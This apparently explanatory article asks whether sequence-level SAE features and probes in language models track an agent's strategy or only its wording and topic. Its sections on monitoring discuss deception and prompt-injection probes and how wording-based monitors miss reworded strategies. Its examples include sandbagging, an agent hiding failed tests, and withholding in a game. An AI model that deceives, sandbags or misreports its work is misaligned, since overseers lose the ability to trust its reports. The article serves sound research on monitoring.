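# Testing whether sequence-level features in language models track an agent's strategy or only its wording and topic

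## Features, strategies and the cues that accompany them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is such a model running inside software that lets it call tools, read the results and continue until it finishes a task. Interpretability research studies the numbers these networks compute on the way to an output. In 2026 several groups published methods for extracting features that describe a whole passage or a whole conversation turn. Each feature gets a short English name, which may describe what an agent is doing, such as "withholding information" or "revising a plan". The name can be wrong because agents that withhold information, for example, tend to use certain phrases, in certain settings, on certain subjects, and a feature that responded only to those would get the same name.

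### Activations, features, probes and steering

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers for that token, the token's activations. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model, the list has 4,096 entries. The residual stream is a running total of what the layers write. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, express it as a sum:

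residual stream at layer ℓ = token embedding + (attention output + MLP output) of layers 1 to ℓ

The embedding encodes the token itself. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position. Because of attention, the same sentence produces different activations when different text comes before it.

A single entry in an activation vector seldom has one meaning, since a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z that is nearly all zeros. Its decoder multiplies z by a matrix and adds a constant to approximate x. Each feature has an activation, which is its value in z, and a direction, which is its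 column in the decoder matrix. If only features 12 and 40 are active on a sentence, with values 3 and 0.5, the SAE rebuilds the sentence's activations as 3 times direction 12 plus 0.5 times direction 40, plus the constant. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 65,536 features, with about 128 active per input.

This training does not produce a description of what feature 12 means. A person, or more often another language model, writes one after reading the texts on which the feature is most active. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally bears on it. Many papers use the word for an SAE coordinate, but training alone does not show that a coordinate meets either condition.

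An ordinary SAE gives each token its own set of feature values, while a sequence-level feature has one value for a whole span, turn or episode. Researchers obtain that value by pooling the token values (taking their mean, sum or maximum) or by training the SAE on averaged activations. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) takes the second approach for conversation turns.

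A probe is simpler than an SAE but, unlike an SAE, requires labels. Researchers collect activations from texts they have already labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and train a classifier to find whatever direction separates the two groups. The classifier is usually linear, which means it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues argue that when a probe flags deception, researchers still need targeted interventions to find out whether it is a false alarm.

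Steering is one such intervention, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model is writing and observes what changes. For example, the experimenter might add the direction of a feature for outlines with Roman numerals while the model answers a question about gardening. If the answer is then divided into sections I, II and III, the direction affects layout.

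### What makes an act strategic

"Strategy" needs a testable definition. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a useful starting point by defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A policy here maps the information available at a decision to an action. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would set another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. The paper also gives the example of a mouse that turns right to reach cheese, which is there nine times in ten. If the cheese is moved so that it is on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse learns this, then turning left would show that it had been after the cheese, while continuing to turn right would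 show that its choice had not depended on where the cheese was.

The same counterfactual test applies to goals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which formally defines intention, gives the example of a gardener who waters her plants so that they grow. If they were guaranteed to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. A strategy is then a policy that links what an agent knows and wants to what it does, and that would produce different actions if its knowledge or goals changed.

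This excludes much behaviour that looks strategic. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish conditioned from tactical deception. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of a belief about how the opponent will react, and would play differently with a different belief. Their example of conditioned deception in AI is a model that researchers fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. Its wrong answers very likely don't depend on what Alice thinks. To tell the two types apart, they recommend putting a model into closely related scenarios that vary what it has reason to believe, and checking whether its actions change accordingly.

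When Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to trained models, they usually count the training process as part of the agent, because a policy whose weights no longer change generally cannot adapt. A language model's weights are fixed too, but an experimenter can say in the prompt that the world is different and so run the test without retraining anything. "Knows" can then simply mean that the information is in the model's context. Smith and colleagues give reasons for claiming no more than this, since a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what the model treats as true, or start a role-play.

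Under this definition, a single transcript cannot contain a strategy, because it records only what the agent did once, while a strategy includes what the agent would have done in other circumstances. This complicates naming sequence-level features, since each takes its value from one transcript. Such a feature can track the strategy only if the model's activations represent the knowledge and goals that the agent's actions depend on, and if the feature picks up that part of the activations. Whether these conditions hold for any given feature is an open empirical question.

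### Words, topic, behaviour and strategy

A feature that is active on an agent's messages might track any of four things. The first three examples in the table come from feature descriptions that Der and colleagues generated; the fourth is hypothetical.

| What the feature tracks | Example | Change that should alter its activation |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | The word "design" and its inflected forms | Replace the word with a synonym |
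| Topic or format | Explanations of neuroscience; outlines with Roman numerals | Change the subject or the layout |
| Behaviour visible in the text | Confidently stating incorrect facts | Make the statement correct |
| Strategy | Answering wrongly in order to seem less capable | Change what the agent knows or wants |

A text's words, format, topic, length and style are surface correlates of a strategy when they tend to accompany it without being part of it.

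Visible behaviour is harder to tell from strategy. In one conversation that Der and colleagues examined, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. Features from an ordinary per-token SAE concerned the topic, digits and numerical reasoning. Features from the turn-averaged SAE concerned the behaviour, giving incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is a real improvement. But the answer alone does not show whether the model made a mistake or worked out 88 and wrote 95 to look weak. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, list several possible sources of the same surface behaviour: following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, a habit, rewarded in training, of finishing the task, or an actual goal.

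The behaviours at the other end of the table are quite easy to separate from their usual wording. One is backtracking, the step in reasoning where someone abandons a plan and tries another. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" shows a change of plan without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word without a change of plan. A feature for backtracking should activate only on the first sentence, and a feature for "wait" only on the second. The two features would be hard to tell apart on ordinary reasoning transcripts, because models write "Wait" just as they reconsider.

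The example came from a concern that features which seem to detect reasoning may only detect words that are common in it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) had tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They took SAE features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text with no reasoning in it. Between 45% and 90% of the features became active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They also point out that steering with a "wait" feature can change a model's style by making it write "wait" more often, even if the feature doesn't represent reconsideration.

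Ma and colleagues offer a reason to expect such features. Suppose a cue word occupies a single direction in activation space, while the reasoning it accompanies varies from text to text and spreads over many. Training an SAE penalises active features, and in their simplified model the penalty shrinks every coordinate by a fixed amount. If the cue has a size of 1 in one coordinate, and the reasoning has the same overall length spread over a hundred coordinates at 0.1 each, a penalty that takes 0.2 off every coordinate leaves the cue at 0.8 and removes the reasoning entirely. They present this only as motivation for their experiments, since the model leaves out how real SAEs train. Moving to longer spans does not remove the problem either. Wang and colleagues note that a feature built to reconstruct an averaged activation is still rewarded for capturing any wording that survives the averaging.

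Agents can follow different strategies even when their visible behaviour is the same. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) built a game in which four players choose among four rooms and only one player knows which room is deadly. Suppose one player proposes a plan that sends another into that room, and a third replies, "Sounds good, let's do that." If the third player is uninformed, the reply is agreement, but Casey and colleagues would classify it as withholding if it came from the informed player. The words, topic, format and visible act are identical in both cases. A feature named "withholding information" should be more active when the informed player replies. If its activation is the same in both cases, "agreeing to a plan" would be the better name.

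The informed player's reply is strategic, even though an uninformed player sent the same words, because the informed player's policy depends on what it knows and what it stands to lose. It would object if the plan sent it to the deadly room itself, and might speak up if it shared the other player's losses. A player that agreed to every plan regardless of what it knew would have no strategy of withholding, but it would still fall into Casey and colleagues' category, which deliberately includes merely leaving others uninformed.

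### What is at stake for monitoring

Researchers want sequence-level features partly to monitor agents at work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes began as diagnostic tools and became active safety monitors. SAE features can also be used for monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), its researchers usually find transcripts with worrying behaviour and identify the features active in them, which they can then use as probes on other transcripts. The same note calls many SAE features "boring" because they respond to syntax or to the specific tokens that express a decision.

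A monitor that follows wording raises alarms on harmless text that shares the wording, and misses the strategy when an agent phrases it in new words. The best measurements of false alarms concern linear probes, not SAE features. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. They compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection, and with a harmless notice formatted like the attack. In applications the probes had seen in training, standard probes flagged a median 80% of the clean moments and 98% of the harmless notices. Each alarm triggers a slower second check, so a false one wastes money and time. Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in deception probes, which often fired when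 a model was being openly sarcastic, reciting a line or translating one.

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAE features miss backtracking when its cue words are absent. They rewrote passages to remove the cue words but keep the backtracking. A feature from an SAE trained on averaged spans still detected backtracking in 66% of the rewritten passages, while features from two token-level SAEs detected it in under 5%. The test used single passages rather than agent episodes.

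A probe can have a high AUROC, the usual headline score, and still miss most positive cases at a strict threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by tool-using agents. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged only 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the falsifying trajectories. Such strict thresholds are hard to avoid because harmless traffic is much more common than attacks. If one item in a hundred is an attack, a monitor that flags 1% of the harmless items raises about as many false alarms as there are attacks.

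Once researchers have stated what a feature is supposed to track and labelled the strategy from a separate source, they can test the feature in order of increasing effort. The first test is whether a classifier given only the text predicts the strategy as well as the feature does. If so, the feature may be tracking only wording. Varying the wording and the strategy independently can rule out topic and format as explanations. Comparing trajectories that contain the same messages but differ in the agent's information or goals can rule out visible behaviour. Scoring new episodes can show whether the feature fits only the examples that suggested it, and steering can show whether the feature affects what the agent does or only accompanies the strategy.

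## How features for passages and turns are built and named

An ordinary SAE with 128 features active on each token yields up to 64,000 feature values for a 500-token turn, which is too many to read through. Pooling and averaging both reduce this to one short list per turn, but pooling happens after the SAE has encoded every token, while averaging happens before it encodes anything. Averaging first can lose a direction that is strong on only a few tokens, because that direction can be weak in the average and the SAE's encoder sets weak values to zero.

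### Pooling the features of single tokens

Write z(t, j) for the value of feature j on token t of an n-token turn. The two usual ways of pooling are:

sum of feature j = z(1, j) + z(2, j) + … + z(n, j)

maximum of feature j = the largest of z(1, j), z(2, j), …, z(n, j)

Suppose one feature has the value 0.2 on 300 tokens of a turn, and another has the value 10 on a single token. Summing ranks the first feature higher, 60 to 10, while taking the maximum ranks the second higher, 10 to 0.2. *Latent Terms* (2026), a study of document search with SAE features, favors the sum because it keeps repeated weak activations that the maximum discards. Der and colleagues noticed the same difference when they read their own lists, where maximum pooling captured the general character of a turn far less reliably. A sum also grows with the length of the turn, so differences in sums between turns may partly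 reflect differences in length. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the mean, which removes this problem.

Most of this research uses single passages or chat turns. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the exception. It pools per-token features over whole agent trajectories by sum, mean, maximum or a yes-or-no value for whether the feature was active at all. It counts only the tokens the agent wrote, leaving out the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), updates from the environment and tool results. The features come from a separate language model that reads the transcript, a procedure called replay, so they show how that model processes the agent's words, which may differ from what the agent's own network computed while writing them. The study looks for features whose pooled values change with a target variable,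 such as progress through training, and treats the high scorers as candidates for validation, which is about as much as a correlation of this kind can support.

### Averaging before encoding

A turn-averaged SAE takes the mean of the activations x(1), …, x(n) in a turn and learns to rebuild that mean:

x̄ = (x(1) + x(2) + … + x(n)) / n

loss = ‖x̄ − decoder(encoder(x̄))‖²

The mean has as many entries as the activations of one token, so the SAE's design doesn't have to change. Der and colleagues trained their SAE on about 1.58 million turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They ran the turns through the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to get the activations. The SAE has 32,768 features. A rule called BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of turns and sets the rest to zero, so a turn has 128 active features on average.

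An SAE trained on single tokens is a poor substitute for one trained on turn averages. Der and colleagues measured squared error as a fraction of the squared size of the vector being rebuilt. On turn averages, the token-level SAE had an error of 0.355, compared with 0.097 for the turn-averaged SAE. The turn-averaged SAE did even worse on single tokens, with an error of 1.799, where an output of all zeros would have scored 1. SAEs trained only on assistant turns rebuilt user turns with 1.5 to 3 times the error. Der and colleagues did not test tool calls or tool results, which make up much of an agent's transcript.

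Their nested variant tries to serve both scales with one SAE. It reserves half the features, the inner group, for the average, while the full set has to rebuild each token:

loss = sum over tokens of ‖x(t) − decoder(encoder(x(t)))‖² + α ‖x̄ − inner decoder(inner encoder(x̄))‖²

With α set to 1, the nested SAE reconstructed averages and tokens almost as accurately as the specialised SAEs, with errors of 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens. The ordinary token-level SAE had an error of 0.162 on tokens. Der and colleagues also trained two separate SAEs, one on the average and one on each token's difference from it, but this pair had a higher error on tokens, 0.212.

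### What an average keeps

Suppose a direction has strength a on m of the n tokens in a turn and is absent from the others. Its strength in the average is then

(m / n) × a

A direction present in all 500 tokens of a turn keeps its full strength, while one confined to 20 tokens keeps 4% and one confined to a single token keeps 0.2%. Turns in the LMSYS data average about 168 tokens, so a direction confined to a 20-token sentence would keep 12% there. Der and colleagues also encoded a 26,920-token financial document as a single span, where such a direction would keep less than 0.1%. The features they list for that document all concern investment and finance.

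Averaging works because it also shrinks irrelevant variation. If the rest of the activation varied independently from token to token with a typical size s, its typical size in the average would be s / √n, or 4.5% of s for 500 tokens. If s equals a, a direction present throughout the turn would be about 22 times as large as this leftover variation, and the 20-token direction would be slightly smaller than it. Real activations are not independent, because each token's activations draw on those of earlier tokens, so the leftover variation is probably larger. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and removes fast ones.

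The encoder can then set a weak signal to zero. For example, if a feature has strength 5 on 20 of 500 tokens and the encoder zeroes every value below 1, encoding first and averaging afterwards gives a small but visible 0.2. If the average comes first, the encoder receives 0.2 and returns zero. A turn-averaged SAE learns its own encoder and might become more sensitive, but the sentence's direction still has to compete for one of about 128 active places with everything present throughout the turn.

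A turn's subject, language, tone and layout usually stay the same throughout. Averaging therefore weakens isolated word cues, such as a single "Wait", and favours topic and style, which are also surface correlates. It also discards order, since the same 500 activation vectors in a different sequence would have the same mean. If one agent checks a result and then misreports it, and another misreports it and then checks, their averages differ only to the extent that the activations on individual tokens reflect what came before.

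Averaging over a turn can dilute the signal of a strategy that an agent carries out in one sentence. Suppose a coding agent writes a 500-token status report, 20 tokens of which tell the user that the tests passed, although the agent has seen them fail. The average keeps 4% of the signal if the model represents the concealment only while writing that sentence, and all of it if the model represents the concealment throughout the report. Experiments on chat turns don't show which of these happens in agents. Detecting omissions depends even more on a persistent representation, because an agent that leaves out the failed tests writes no sentence in which to look for the strategy. Averaging doesn't dilute the signal in a short message like the informed player's "Sounds good, let's do that" in *Four Bridges*, which is a whole turn.

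Shorter spans also help. A 20-token sentence that falls entirely inside a 32-token passage keeps 63% of its strength. But the researcher has to choose the length before knowing how long the strategic act is, and a long episode again produces many lists to read.

### Predicting the neighbouring passage

Wang and colleagues work with passages of 32 to 512 tokens, which they call chunks. They take two adjacent chunks from a document, A and B, compute the average activation of each, and train SAEs on three targets:

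- Mean-Chunk receives the average of A and rebuilds the average of A.
- Cross-Chunk receives the average of A and predicts the average of B, and also does the reverse.
- Joint-Chunk does both from one set of features. All of them rebuild A, the first half of them also predict B, and in the main experiments the prediction counts a quarter as much as the rebuilding.

Mean-Chunk is the turn-averaged design applied to ordinary documents. Cross-Chunk instead trains the features of one passage, A, to predict another, B. Under squared error, the best prediction of B is its expected value given what the encoder has kept from A, so keeping a detail of A reduces the error only if the detail helps predict B. Training therefore rewards keeping what the two passages share. This is usually the topic, as Wang and colleagues point out, but it can also be the genre or the author's manner. The shared content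 would include a strategy that ran through both passages, but not one that an agent carried out in a single sentence of A, unless B contained evidence of it.

The results fit this account. Given a passage and 749 candidates of equal length, Cross-Chunk's features ranked the passage's true neighbour in the top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE, even though the pairs had few words in common. Cross-Chunk was also best at sorting scientific papers into fields such as economics and physics. A good representation of subject matter helps with both tasks. Mean-Chunk, which lacks Cross-Chunk's target, was the design that detected backtracking in passages without its cue words.

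Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary network, without the sparsity limit, to predict one chunk's average from the other's, and it accounted for 68% of the variance. Most of what distinguishes one passage's average from another's is therefore already present in the neighboring chunk, before an SAE is trained to extract it.

Wang and colleagues process each chunk separately, so that the model cannot see the text before it and the encoder never reads the passage it has to predict. This creates a further difficulty for agents, whose replies are often strategic because of something in an earlier tool result or in their instructions. Activations computed from the reply alone contain neither. A researcher could compute the activations with the full history in context and give those to the SAE, but they would differ from its training inputs.

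### Neighbouring tokens and reasoning steps

Some designs look for high-level features without averaging. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep one set of features per token but reserve 20% of them for high-level content. These have to rebuild the token's activations as well as they can by themselves, and an extra term in the loss pushes their values on neighbouring tokens to be alike. With h(t) for the high-level features on token t, and s for cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point the same way), the term is

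−log [ exp s(h(t), h(t−1)) / sum over j of exp s(h(t), h⁽ʲ⁾(t−1)) ]

plus its mirror image with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. The index j runs over all the pairs of neighbouring tokens in the training batch, so the loss falls when a token resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles tokens from elsewhere. Without that comparison, the high-level features could satisfy the term by never changing at all.

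The design is based on the assumption that meaning changes slowly along a text and grammar changes quickly. Bhalla and colleagues tested the resulting features on exam questions, using the subject category, such as "High School European History", as the label for meaning. The high-level features predicted this label much better than ordinary SAE features did. This shows that the features carry topic, but it is little evidence about whether they carry purpose. Der and colleagues doubt the design's assumption, because conceptual features in ordinary SAEs often activate at scattered positions rather than in smooth runs.

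A case study in the same paper shows that a reasonable name can still miss what makes a feature active. Bhalla and colleagues compared pairs of chatbot replies, one chosen and one rejected by human raters. Features named "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases" were more active on the rejected replies. The raters had no evident objection to transition words, but rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38, and the activity of these features tracked that difference in length. Raters often had to choose between a harmful reply and an unhelpful one, and the unhelpful one they preferred was frequently a single irrelevant sentence.

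Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, split a model's written reasoning into steps and represented each step by the activations at the line break that ends it. Attention can bring information from the whole step to that position, so this method avoids the dilution that comes from averaging activations across the step, but it depends on the model collecting the relevant information there. They trained a small SAE of 2,048 features on responses to 500 mathematics problems and found features for reflection and backtracking. The features also separated by response length, with one cluster for responses under 1,000 tokens and another for those over 8,000.

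Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, depart furthest from an ordinary SAE, because their network rebuilds the words of a reasoning step and not a model's activations. An encoder, which starts as a copy of a small language model, reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and compresses the result into a few active features. A decoder receives the problem, the earlier steps and those features, and has to write the current step:

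loss = −(1 / L) × sum over i of log P(token i | context, features, earlier tokens of the step) + λ × sum of feature values

L is the number of tokens in the step, and λ sets the penalty on active features. Since the decoder already has the context, the features only need to encode what the step adds.

This loss rewards exact wording, and the features reflect that. On grade-school mathematics, classifiers using the Qwen version's features predicted a step's length with an error of about 2 tokens, compared with 28 for always guessing the average length. They narrowed the step's first word down to the equivalent of 4 equally likely options, compared with 61 for a guess based on overall frequency. They were less successful at predicting whether the step was correct, with 78.6% accuracy compared with 70.5% for always guessing the more common answer.

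Yang and colleagues also wanted the features to leave out background. To check, they decoded a step's features in the context of a different problem and asked language models whether the output repeated the original background. The average scores were all above 4.9 on a scale where 5 means fully independent. Leaving out background makes the features less useful for studying strategy, because a strategy links what an agent already knew to an act, and that knowledge is part of the background. The features may still retain some of this link, since a classifier using them could tell whether a step followed logically from the earlier ones in 76.6% of cases, compared with 55.1% for always choosing the more common answer.

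### How a feature gets its name

Features are usually named from the texts that activate them most. *From Input to Output* (2026) calls this input-side interpretation, to distinguish it from output-side methods, which start from the model's output. Der and colleagues had Claude name each feature from its top 25 examples. Claude read whole turns with one activation value each for turn-averaged features, and texts with the most active tokens marked for per-token features. Marking tokens encourages names about words, while showing whole turns encourages names about the turn, so the prompts may explain part of the difference between the two sets of names. Der and colleagues list this as a limitation.

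Wang and colleagues go further by asking the naming model for a general pattern of topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function and telling it, "Do not search for a trigger token". They used the same prompt for every SAE they compared, which makes the comparison fair. But a feature that responded to a single word would still receive a name about subject or purpose, because the prompt rules out the explanation that a sceptic would want to check first. The prompt also encourages the naming model to infer an intention from text alone.

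The strongest examples may represent only a small part of what a feature does. Der and colleagues report that one turn-averaged feature, named "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", was active on 18.3% of held-out turns. That would be about 58,000 of their 316,000 held-out assistant turns, but the naming model read only 25 turns. It seems unlikely that nearly a fifth of chatbot replies decline to predict the future.

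The same feature ranked first when Der and colleagues prompted Qwen either to make up facts confidently or to admit uncertainty, and ranked features by how much more active they were on the made-up answers. It was 45 times as active on those answers, although its name describes almost the opposite behaviour. For instructions to be concise, the top feature was "Mixed safety refusals and borderline harmful content responses". Other rankings were more sensible, such as prompts for poetry bringing up features for poems and verse. Der and colleagues attribute some of the noise to unintended changes of style between the two sets of responses, but names that are too narrow would produce the same pattern.

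Yang and colleagues started from wording, using a program to extract text patterns that predicted when each feature would be active. Gemini-3-Pro then gave the patterns labels of three to six words, which the researchers grouped under headings such as "Reasoning". For the Qwen version on grade-school mathematics, the patterns reached an F1 score of 79%. F1 combines the share of predicted activations that were real with the share of real activations that the patterns predicted. The activity of a feature under a heading like "Reasoning" can therefore be largely predictable from phrases.

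Zhang and colleagues first had GPT-5 label every step as reflection, backtracking or other, and then looked for the features most active on each group. To validate the labels, they compared them with a keyword search that counted "Wait" as reflection and "Alternatively" as backtracking. The two methods agreed on more than 85% of steps. They take this as a sign that the labels are reliable, but it also means the labels can do little to separate a behaviour from its usual words. The figure is hard to interpret either way, because it includes the steps that both methods called "other", which could account for most of the agreement.

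### What the tests of names measure

The simplest check asks whether a name predicts where its feature is active. Wang and colleagues show a judge, itself a language model, the name and eight passages, four of which activate the feature, and ask it to pick them out. The score for a feature is

2pq / (p + q)

where p is the share of active passages the judge accepts and q the share of inactive ones it rejects. A name that fits all four active passages but also two of the inactive ones scores 0.67. Such scores reward accurate names at any level of abstraction, since "the word 'design'" can be as accurate as "incorrect answers". When Bhalla and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs for the model Gemma 2 2B, their Temporal SAE and two ordinary designs all scored 0.83, even though the Temporal features carried much more information about subject matter.

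Other tests ask whether the names describe a turn well, or whether the features are abstract.

| Test | What the judge reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10-way matching (Der and colleagues) | The names of one turn's features; the text of that turn and nine random others | Per-token features pooled by maximum 95.0%; turn-averaged 73.9%; guessing 10% |
| Coverage (Der and colleagues) | A summary of the turn in 24 fields; two lists of feature names | Turn-averaged preferred to per-token maximum in 79.7% of comparisons |
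| Census of high-level features (Wang and colleagues) | Ten passages that strongly activate one feature, without activation values or inactive passages | Mean-Chunk 34.8%; BatchTopK 17.2% |

In the matching test, per-token features score highest because rare words identify a text. A name like "the word 'design' and its inflected forms" describes a turn poorly but makes it easy to pick out from ten. Turn-averaged features score lower, as expected if they lost such detail. The lower score doesn't show that they gained anything in exchange, since the nested SAE with maximum pooling scored even lower, at 57.3%, and also came last in the coverage test.

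To assess coverage, the judge compares the names with a summary of the turn written by another call to a language model, with fields including topic, tone, structure, factuality and intent. The preference for turn-averaged features is fairly robust, but its size depends on the judge. In an appendix, Der and colleagues tried four configurations and found preferences of 67.8%, 74.8% and 84.4% in three of them. In the fourth, where they wrote the start of the judge's answer, the result was 50.6%, no better than chance. Anthropic's short account of the work gives 77%. Turn-averaged features also scored slightly higher on a separate measure that used the numerical similarity between names and summary fields instead of a judge.

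The "intent" field is a poor test of strategy because the summarising model fills it in from the text of the turn. If an agent writes a helpful-sounding report to hide a failure, the model will probably record the intent as informing the user, and a list of names that matches this description will count as good coverage.

The census is the most direct attempt to rule out wording. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of its ten strong passages, each from a different document, shared a concept, and if no rule about words, punctuation or format could explain the pattern. Of the sampled features, 34.8% were high-level in Mean-Chunk, compared with 17.2% in BatchTopK, the ordinary token-level SAE, and 16.8% in the Temporal SAE, though only a fifth of the Temporal SAE's features are meant to be high-level.

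Mean-Chunk doubled the share of features that passed, but about two-thirds of its features still failed. The test is also easier to pass than it may seem. The instructions tell the judge not to count general topical consistency as a concept, but a specific subject such as volcanic eruptions would qualify. And because the judge sees no inactive passages, it cannot tell whether a feature fails to activate on other texts about the same concept, or whether a word common to the strongly activating passages would also activate the feature in an unrelated text. Wang and colleagues examine the second possibility separately, using rewritten passages.

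All these tests score features against the text. A summariser given only the reply from *Four Bridges* would describe the informed and uninformed players' turns in the same way, so the coverage test would not favour a feature that was active only for the informed player over one that was equally active for both. To reward the first feature, a test would need a label for what each player knew.

### The number puzzle

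A feature's name can leave much unclear about what the feature tracks. For example, one reply gave 95 instead of 88 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. Two of the turn-averaged features active on it were named "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". Der and colleagues conclude that these features identify the answer as incorrect.

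They may do so, but a feature that responds to digit-exclusion puzzles, whether the answer is right or wrong, would also have been active. It could have received the same name if chatbots usually get these puzzles wrong. Suppose nine in ten such replies in the collection are wrong. The top 25 examples of a feature that doesn't depend on correctness would then include about 22 or 23 wrong answers, and a naming model could reasonably use the word "incorrect".

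An appendix prints some of the strongest examples. For the first feature, one reply gives 4449 as the highest number below 5555 without a 5, where the answer should be 4999. Another gives 99 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. For the second feature, one example is the reply with 95, and another gives 119 as the largest prime number below 100. All four replies are wrong, but they also have nearly the same form, since each names the highest or largest number below some limit. The nested SAE provides better evidence for an error feature, because its closest match was also active on wrong answers to word puzzles, which share neither digits nor limits with the original. One of these answers gives "Chloé" as the name of an animal.

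Neither the main text nor the appendices report the feature's activation on the same exchange with 88 in place of 95, though measuring it requires only one more pass through the model. A sharp drop in activation would justify the word "incorrect" in the feature's name. If the activation stayed the same, "answers to digit-exclusion puzzles" would be a more accurate name.

The comparison would be demanding because activations are averaged over the whole sentence. Attention in these models reaches only backwards, so every activation before the answer is identical in the two versions. The sentence has roughly 20 tokens, and only the activations at the last three, the digits of the answer and the full stop, can differ, so about 85% of the average is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A feature could use all 20 tokens to track the puzzle but only the last three to track the error.

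One pair would not be enough to tell whether a feature tracks correctness, since 88 also differs from 95 in other ways, such as repeating a digit. A better test would use many puzzles, with several right and wrong answers of similar form. It could also keep the reply fixed and change the question. The bare reply "95" is wrong when the task is to find the highest number below 100 without a 9, but right when the task is to find the highest multiple of 5 below 100. A feature that distinguished these two cases could not be relying on the reply's wording. It might still be responding to the topic of the question, so the questions would need to vary as well.

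Even a feature that passed would be tracking the error only as it appears to a reader. The LMSYS conversations date from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, so another model wrote "95" and Qwen only processed the text afterwards. Qwen's activations may reflect that the answer is wrong, but they contain no information about whether that model had worked out 88 first, beyond what can be inferred from the text.

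## Stating the claim and labelling the strategy

The feature name "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" is nearly a testable claim, because correcting the answer should lower the feature's activation. "Withholding information" is much less testable, because it doesn't specify who has to know what, whether silence counts, or whether an agent that keeps a secret on instructions is withholding anything. Researchers need to settle these questions before running a test, since afterwards almost any pattern of activations will fit some reading of the name.

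### From a name to a claim

A testable claim states what the feature responds to, what it ignores, in which settings, and what result would count against it. For *Four Bridges*, the claim might be:

> When a player replies to a plan that sends someone else into the deadly room, the feature is more active if the player knows the room is deadly and gains by keeping quiet. Its activation does not depend on the reply's wording, length or tone. The claim covers replies in this game, with activations computed from the player's full context. It fails if the feature separates replies by players who meet both conditions from matched replies by other players with an AUROC below 0.8.

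The 0.8 figure is arbitrary, but the researchers have to choose it in advance. "Gains" has a definite meaning because the game has fixed payoffs. A player alone in a room with food scores 2, two players who share a room with food score 1 each, and a player in the deadly room loses 1. The informed player therefore does better if a rival walks into the deadly room than if the rival shares its food.

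In Gupta and colleagues' checklist, researchers define the behaviour in one to three sentences, list the near misses that the definition excludes, and write down two to five other explanations for the same pattern. This feature has at least five such explanations.

| Rival explanation | Case in which the rival predicts high activation and the claim predicts low |
|---|---|
| Topic | Players discuss dangerous rooms, and nobody has private information |
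| Having a secret | The informed player names the deadly room |
| Following an instruction | A player keeps a harmless fact secret because the prompt says to |
| Role-play | An actor in a rehearsal recites the line of a character who is withholding something |
| Confusion | The informed player mixes up the room names and agrees to the plan by mistake |

Some of these rival explanations are serious in this game. Casey and colleagues note that the prompt tells every agent to maximise its score and tells the informed agent that its knowledge is secret, so an agent might keep quiet because it takes the secrecy as an order. Comparing informed with uninformed players also can't distinguish a feature that tracks strategy from one that is active whenever the context contains a secret. Runs in which the informed player speaks up would separate the two, and some models produce many such runs. GPT-5.6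 Terra, for example, named the deadly room in 78% of its informed runs. But speaking up also changes the message's wording, so this comparison needs its own controls for wording.

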